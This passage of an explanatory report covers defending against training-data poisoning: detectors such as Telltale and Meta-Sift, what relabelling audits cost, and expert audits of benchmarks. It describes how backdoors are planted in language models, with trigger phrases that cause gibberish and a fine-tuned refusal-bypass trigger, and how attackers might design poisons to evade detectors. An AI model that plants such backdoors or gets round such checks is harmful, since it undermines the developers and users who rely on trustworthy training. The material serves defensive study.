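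A company with no such lead would have to inspect images at random. With 500 poisons in the purchased set, it would need to inspect about 470 images for a 95% chance of including at least two poisons, or 46 if it knew which class to search. With 25 poisons in the whole set, it would need to inspect about 8,800. These figures assume that the inspector recognises every poison, which is realistic only if the inspector can compare the images with their originals.

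The clean examples need the same care. If 500 of a class's 5,000 images are poisoned and the company picks two from that class without inspecting them properly, there is a 19% chance that at least one is poisoned. Han and colleagues didn't test how such a mistake would affect SAGE. Meta-Sift might be a good way to choose these examples, though neither paper includes a test of this. The examples also have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues drew them at random from the whole dataset, SAGE deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

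### Telltale: watching how each item is learned

In 2025, Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, introduced Telltale, which needs neither a reference set nor confirmed poisons. It trains a model on the suspect data and records the loss on every item after each pass. The size of the loss isn't a reliable sign of poison, because it tends to be lower than normal for ordinary backdoors and higher than normal for Narcissus. Telltale instead examines how the loss fluctuates:

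1. It discards the record up to the point where training levels off, because clean and poisoned items differ more clearly after that.
2. A small network compresses what remains of each item's loss curve, which reduces the noise.
3. A Fourier transform re-expresses the curve as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations.
4. A clustering algorithm groups similar items and flags those that don't fit. It doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance, so it can put a clean dataset into a single group.

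The Fourier transform matters a great deal. Without it, the false alarm rate on one backdoor rose to 40.1%.

Gao and colleagues tested Telltale on a copy of CIFAR-10 in which 25 of the 50,000 images were Narcissus poisons. It caught about 96% of the poisons and wrongly flagged 0.61% of the clean images, so its list would contain 24 poisons and about 305 clean images. On an untouched copy of CIFAR-10, it flagged 1.24%, or about 620 images, which is more than it flagged in the poisoned copy.

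Someone still has to inspect the flagged images to find out whether there was an attack. Inspecting about 60 of the 329 would give a 95% chance of including two poisons. Without the list, it would take 8,800 images chosen at random to have the same chance. The company could then give those two poisons to SAGE to search for any that Telltale had missed, but neither paper tests this combination. Telltale also hasn't been tested on attacks that aim at a single chosen picture.

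A newer detector, *HalluProbe*, checks finished vision-language models instead of their training data. It adds noise to ordinary photographs and looks for one word, such as "dog", that keeps appearing in the model's descriptions whatever the picture shows. Its main tests used attacks that change labels, and a positive result doesn't identify the poisoned items.

### Attackers who know the defence

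Of the methods that search the data, Meta-Sift has had the most demanding test. Zeng and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of the method and access to the whole dataset. The attacker altered the poisons either to be easy for a model trained on clean data to classify or to score highly on trained copies of Meta-Sift. Zeng and colleagues tested both versions with targeted label flipping, Narcissus and a patch backdoor, and all 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected were still clean. But Meta-Sift trained new networks after the attacker had altered the poisons. A stronger attacker would plan for that, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether such an attack is possible. Meta-Sift also assumes that poisons are a minority, but a vendor who supplied a whole class could poison most of it.

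Gao and colleagues tested Telltale on an attack designed to evade other defences. The attack adds pictures that carry the trigger but keep their true labels, to make poisoned and clean pictures hard to separate in feature space. Telltale caught 95.3% of the poisons, with a false alarm rate of 2.0%. However, an attacker who knew about Telltale would try to make the loss on each poison fluctuate like the loss on a clean picture.

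Neither Peri and colleagues, who tested Deep k-NN, nor Han and colleagues, who tested SAGE, tried an attacker who knew about the defence. Han and colleagues argue that an attacker would have neither the weights of SAGE's feature network nor the list of verified images. Lacking the weights may not hinder an attacker much, because CIFAR-100 is public and their paper explains how to train the network. An attacker could therefore train a similar one and design poisons against it. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could make the poisons less alike. Each poison would probably do less harm, but confirming two of them would reveal less about the rest. An attacker might also plant a few clumsy poisons for inspectors to find, hoping that SAGE would then search for the wrong thing.

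## What relabelling costs as datasets grow

Nearly all the cost of a relabelling audit is people's time. If $r$ readers each spend $t$ minutes on each of $n$ items and earn $w$ an hour, the audit costs

$$C = \frac{n\,r\,t}{60}\,w + \frac{n\,d\,t_a}{60}\,w_a,$$

where $d$ is the share of items on which the readers disagree, $t_a$ is the number of minutes an adjudicator needs to settle each one, and $w_a$ is the adjudicator's hourly pay.

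If each reading takes 30 seconds, having two readers each relabel all 50,000 purchased images would take about 833 person-hours. A random sample of 300 would take 5 person-hours, and the 3,432 images on the model's dog-to-cat list would take about 57.

Two readers with the error rates that Zeng and colleagues measured would disagree on about one image in six. If each disagreement takes two minutes to settle, adjudication adds a third to the relabelling hours. It may add less if readers disagree less often. For *LongBanana* (2026), a test of image generators, two people assigned labels independently and experts adjudicated 9.2% of them. At that rate, adjudication would add less than a fifth.

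Seeded flips and clean controls also add a lot of reading time to small audits, because they take as long to read as real items. Adding 200 seeded flips and 1,000 clean controls to a sample of 300 raises the reading time from 5 hours to 25. The extra time is worthwhile for an accurate error rate, but a company that only wants to know whether there are any flips could manage with far fewer of these added items.

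### Is the second reader worth the money?

Klie and colleagues note that dataset builders often collect only one label per item to save money. Auditors can do the same, and for some purposes that is the better choice.

Ten hours is enough to read 1,200 images once or 600 images twice. If the purchased set contains 300 flips and each reader catches 92% of those they see, the chance of catching none is about 0.1% with single readings and 3% with double readings. Reading new images therefore finds flips faster than rereading old ones. But when flips are rare, most of a single reader's flags are false alarms, so someone still has to check them.

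A compromise is to have one reader label every image and a second reader label only those where the first disagrees with the label in the file. With 1,500 flips in the purchased set, this would take about 465 hours instead of the 833 needed for two full readings. The first reader would miss about 125 flips, while two full readings would miss only about ten. The full second reading would take more than three extra hours for each additional flip it caught. Mixing in some undisputed images would keep the second reader blinded to which ones are disputed.

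### What readers earn

Crowd workers are the cheapest readers. Prolific, a platform where companies and researchers recruit people for online tasks, sets a minimum pay of $8 an hour and recommends at least $12 (*What is your pricing?*). Companies also pay Prolific a fee of 42.857%, so an hour of work at $12 costs them $17.14.

Employed data workers earn similar amounts. The Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025) gives a median of $15 an hour among 160 workers in the United States. More than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt that it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they had too little training for. A union survey may attract workers with complaints, but the company should still time a few careful readers before fixing a budget of 30 seconds per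 image.

Specialists cost several times as much. The data supplier Mercor says its average rate is $86 an hour, and its job adverts range from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*).

Doctors' rates vary widely even within one specialty. Outlier's *Radiologists Needed for AI Training* (2026) offers up to $120 an hour, while Mercor's *Interventional Radiologist* offers $180 to $400. For comparison, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts average US hourly pay at $122.99 for family doctors, $155.55 for dermatologists and $218.72 for cardiologists.

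The table applies three of these rates to the shared example, with two readers and an adjudicator who are all paid the same. The dermatologist column is for a skin-photograph dataset of the same size.

| Audit | Hours, with adjudication | Crowd workers, $17.14 | Specialists, $86 | Dermatologists, $155.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 300 | 7 | $110 | $570 | $1,000 |
| Ranked list of 3,432 | 76 | $1,300 | $6,500 | $11,800 |
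| All 50,000 | 1,110 | $19,000 | $95,000 | $173,000 |

A buyer would pay more than the last two columns show, because Mercor's figure appears to be what the experts receive, and the official wages leave out employers' spending on benefits. Dermatologists would probably also need more than 30 seconds for a difficult lesion.

Some projects pay by the item. *LabCompiler* (2026), which tests whether software can correct faulty laboratory instructions, paid experts $10 for each of the 259 examples it kept, or $2,590 in all. At Mercor's average rate, $10 buys seven minutes of work. Payment shouldn't depend on the verdict, because paying only for kept examples gives experts a reason to keep doubtful ones, and paying an auditor for each error found would encourage false alarms.

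### What large expert audits have found

The best-documented expert audits are of SWE-bench, which tests whether AI models can fix reported faults in real software. Fixes are graded with automated tests, so a bad test has the same effect as a wrong label.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these problems. Candidates first had to pass an exam based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers then rated each problem separately, and OpenAI discarded it if any one of them raised a serious objection. The developers objected to 38.3% of the problem descriptions and 61.1% of the tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the problems and selected 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

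OpenAI's screening took 5,097 readings, which would have cost about $219,000 at half an hour each and $86 an hour. Discarding an item whenever one reader objects avoids the cost of adjudication but also loses good items. If each reader had the false alarm rate from the META-SIFT study, three readers would throw out a quarter of all good items. OpenAI acknowledges that its screening was probably too strict. The rule suits a test that needs only 500 good problems better than a training set whose owner has paid for every item.

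Even so, many bad problems remained. The research group Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified was flawed, basing that estimate partly on the fact that three people had checked every problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then reported a second audit, of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every objection.

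They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required specific code details, such as a function name that the description never mentioned, and so rejected correct solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But it amounts to 82 flawed problems, or at least 16% of the 500. Three developers had passed each of them. Reviewers can't easily imagine all the correct solutions a test would reject, and the model's repeated failures probably helped the engineers find the flaws.

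Three audits of other AI tests also reported their results in detail. *ATBench* (2026) contains records of AI agents' actions, labelled safe or unsafe. *SALUS* (2026) examined BIRD, in which models translate questions into database queries. *LongBanana* records whether generated pictures meet each item on a checklist.

| Audit | Items checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ATBench*, five of its creators | All 1,000 | 5 safe-or-unsafe labels changed |
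| *LongBanana*, experts | 5,604 chosen at random from 46,700 | 3.34% corrected |
| *SALUS*, manual review of BIRD | 200 chosen at random from 1,534 | 34.0% wrong |

The very low figure for *ATBench* comes from people reviewing their own project's labels, apparently while able to see those labels. They also found that automatic filtering had removed many obvious errors but had not made the detailed labels, such as the type of risk, good enough to release.

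Auditing a sample doesn't repair the rest of the dataset. In *LongBanana*, an error rate of 3.34% implies about 1,560 wrong labels. The experts also checked labels related to the errors they had found, but the audit and these checks together changed only 1.3% of the labels, or about 600, so roughly 950 wrong labels probably remained. The corrections that BIRD's maintainers published in November 2025 were also incomplete. They changed 21 of the 68 faulty tasks in the *SALUS* sample and left the other 47 as they were.

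Software can reduce the amount reviewers have to read, but the saving may not be real if the software misses most of the errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a collection of scanned pages and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. Confident learning, an automated method, estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0% and found at most 22.8% of the wrong labels. Non-specialists had assigned the original categories, and their mistakes were so consistent that a model trained on the labels learned the mistakes as correct.

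### A fixed share or a fixed number?

As a dataset grows, the number of items experts have to relabel to detect an attack depends on whether the attacker has to poison more items too. If the attack requires poisoning a fixed share of the data, the necessary sample stays almost the same size. If it requires only a fixed number of poisoned items, those items become rarer, and the sample has to grow in proportion to the dataset.

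| Items in the dataset | Reads to find one poison if 0.5% are poisoned | Reads to find one poison if 250 are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 594 | 594 |
| 1 million | 598 | 11,900 |
| 260 million | 598 | 3.1 million |

These figures use the detection formula for a 95% chance of finding at least one poison, and assume that readers recognise every poison they see.

Some attacks must poison a certain share of the data, including the one in which Draganov and colleagues passed on a hidden bias through ordinary answers. The evidence doesn't show whether FLIP must too, because the figure of 300 flips comes from a set of 50,000 images. If 300 flips were still enough in a set of 5 million, an auditor would need about 50,000 reads to find one flipped label.

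For language models, there is direct evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it.

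Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, even though those documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

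Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally do afterwards. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

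### Reading 3.1 million documents

If a document averages 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training text is about 260 million documents. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents, auditors would have to read about 3.1 million. With one reader per document and three minutes per reading, that would take 155,000 hours, or 77 people working full time for a year. It would cost about $2.7 million at the crowd rate and $13.3 million at Mercor's average.

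The poisoned documents in this case all contain the same trigger phrase, so once a reader found one, a program could search for the phrase and remove the rest. If the documents shared no wording, readers would have to find them one by one. To cut the number of poisoned documents from 250 to 100, which was too few for the attack to work in the experiments, they would have to read about 60% of the text, or 156 million documents.

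A developer wouldn't use people to look for pages of random tokens, because software can easily filter those out. The calculation matters more for poison that looks like ordinary writing, but readers are much less likely to recognise that kind of poison than the calculation assumes.

Fine-tuning data is still small enough to sample. A reader needs to check about 1,190 examples to find one of 250 poisons in a set of 100,000. At three minutes each, this takes about 60 hours and costs $5,100 at Mercor's average hourly rate. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though they say it is less well studied how practical such an attack would be.

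### Spending on source control instead

A company can also pay for source control, which means limiting who can add or change training data and recording what they do. The cost depends mainly on the number of suppliers and computer systems, rather than the number of items.

For the purchased set, suppose an engineer on $86 an hour spends two weeks (a guess) restricting access to the label file, recording checksums and arranging for the vendor to preserve each annotator's original answers. That would cost about $6,900, close to the $6,500 for having specialists read the ranked list. With 500,000 images from the same vendor, the engineer's work would cost little more, while relabelling everything would cost ten times as much.

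Source control also guards against some tampering that relabelling can't detect, such as faint changes to images after collection. It doesn't stop contributors from submitting false labels or poisoned images themselves. For a dataset of this size, the company can afford both source control and relabelling a sample of several hundred images.

Reading enough web text to audit it is expensive, so controlling its sources becomes more important. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their material into a training set, not by the number of documents they could write, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer. If so, controls on what enters the dataset target the hardest part of the attack.

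Restrictions on data sources are difficult to apply to sites that anyone can edit. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training set. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest model. Excluding unknown websites wouldn't prevent this, because most developers would approve Wikipedia.

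### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires protection against data poisoning only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change how they behave. Their safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data.

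The article doesn't specify a relabelling audit, a sample size or a tolerable number of false labels, so a company has to justify its own choices. The duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).
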